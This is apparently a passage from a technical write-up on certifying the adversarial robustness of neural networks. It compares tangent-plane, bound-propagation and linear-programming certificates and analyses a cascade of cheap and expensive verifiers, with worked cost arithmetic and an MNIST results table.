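2. the radius from bound propagation with optimised slopes, on the same network,
3. the true distance, from the linear program for convex networks.

Dividing each of the first two results by the third gives the tightness of that certificate. Repeating step 3 with an exact verifier on the one-hidden-layer network would show which of the two networks is more robust. Both comparisons are possible under l_1 and l_∞. Under l_2, a convex quadratic program gives the true distance on the convex network.

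Bound propagation can choose the tangent plane as one of its bounding planes for such a network, so with fully optimised slopes it never gives a smaller radius than the tangent-plane certificate. The only possible advantage of the tangent-plane certificate on this network is therefore speed. How much smaller its radius is on a trained network still has to be measured. In the small examples earlier, its radius was between 56% and 100% of the true distance.

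Bound propagation, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing can all run on a feature-convex network, although smoothing would certify the network's vote over noisy inputs instead of the network. The tangent-plane formula requires convexity, so it can't run on the ResNets or the ordinary one-hidden-layer network.

The absolute values in the CIFAR-10 network's feature map generally make the true distance too hard to compute. An attack would still give an upper bound, and branch and bound might give a lower bound. If an attack found a perturbation only slightly larger than the tangent-plane radius, that would show the certificate is nearly tight for that image.

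### Certificates compared on the same network

In 2018, Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip and compared them with other certificates on fixed networks. The method needing the least computation, which multiplies the norms of the layers, gave radii near zero on deep networks. On networks small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, the new methods gave radii one-third to one-half of the true distances, but ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

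For larger networks, Weng and colleagues compared their certified radii with those from linear programming. The radii were within 35% of each other, and usually within about 10%. The new methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster and could certify networks with seven layers and more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core. Attacks on the same networks gave upper bounds on the true distances.

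Because the networks were the same, these differences can come only from the certificates, and they are large. A certificate that finds only a third of the true distance can make a network look less robust than another that is twice as fragile. More recent comparisons on fixed networks also show large differences. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 experiment, for example, replacing the layer product with local Lipschitz constants made the average certified radius six times as large.

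Comparing certificates on the same network can still favour one of them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) describes how certified accuracy can drop when the verifier differs from the one used in training. For instance, a network trained to have tight interval bounds may appear fragile under a different method. Similarly, a feature-convex network suits the tangent-plane formula, and the penalty on its gradient enlarges the radii that the formula computes. A fair ranking therefore requires testing the certificates on several networks trained in different ways.

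### Cheap certificates first

An input is safe if any sound method certifies it, even if every other method fails to. Maleki and colleagues therefore combine verifiers in a cascade, which runs the fastest verifier on all inputs and passes only the uncertified ones to a slower, tighter verifier.

If the fast verifier takes time c₁ per input and certifies a share s of the inputs, and the slow one takes c₂ per input, the cascade takes c₁ + (1 − s)c₂ per input on average. It saves time compared with running the slow verifier alone whenever c₁ is less than s·c₂. For example, a fast verifier that takes a thousandth of the slow one's time saves time overall if it certifies more than one input in a thousand.

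In their main example, Maleki and colleagues certified a one-hidden-layer MNIST network against l_∞ perturbations. The cheap verifier was based on linear programming and the expensive one on semidefinite programming:

| | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier alone | 14% | – |
| Expensive verifier alone | 22% | 156 minutes |
| Cascade | 36% | 72 minutes |
| Upper bound from attacks | 48% | – |

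The cascade more than halved the running time and closed over half of the gap between the slower verifier's certified accuracy and the upper bound. This gain in accuracy is surprising, because a tighter relaxation should certify everything that a looser one does. Maleki and colleagues attribute it to the slower solver often failing to converge, and to both verifiers differing from the method used in training.

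The numbers support the first explanation. The two shares add up to exactly 36%, which suggests that the verifiers had no certified inputs in common. The cascade also cut running time by 54% by skipping the slower verifier on only 14% of the inputs. Those inputs must have taken far longer than average, as expected if the solver had trouble converging on them. Much of the gain in this example therefore seems to come from avoiding an unreliable solver. With a solver that always converged, a cascade would save time but certify no more inputs than the tighter verifier alone.

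Maleki and colleagues also apply the idea within the slow verifier. The verifier starts with a coarse relaxation, adds constraints in stages, and stops as soon as the input is certified. A faster version keeps only the constraints that tighten the bound most, but loses a few certificates. In their experiments, running time fell by up to about 90%.

The method is called "model-agnostic" because its guarantees do not depend on how the network was trained. It still uses the network's layers, since both verifiers in the example compute their bounds from the weights.

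Running an attack before the slower verifier could shorten such a cascade further. In the example, attacks succeeded on at least 52% of the inputs. No sound verifier can certify these inputs, so the slower verifier could skip them. Many verification tools begin with an attack for this reason.

A feature-convex network with the identity as its feature map allows a simple cascade. The tangent-plane certificate runs first, taking about two milliseconds and covering many radii at once. For images it doesn't settle, a program can add a few more tangent planes, then solve the linear program only for those still undecided. If the linear program took two seconds and the faster steps settled 90% of the images, the average would be about 0.2 seconds per image, and every image would get an exact answer.
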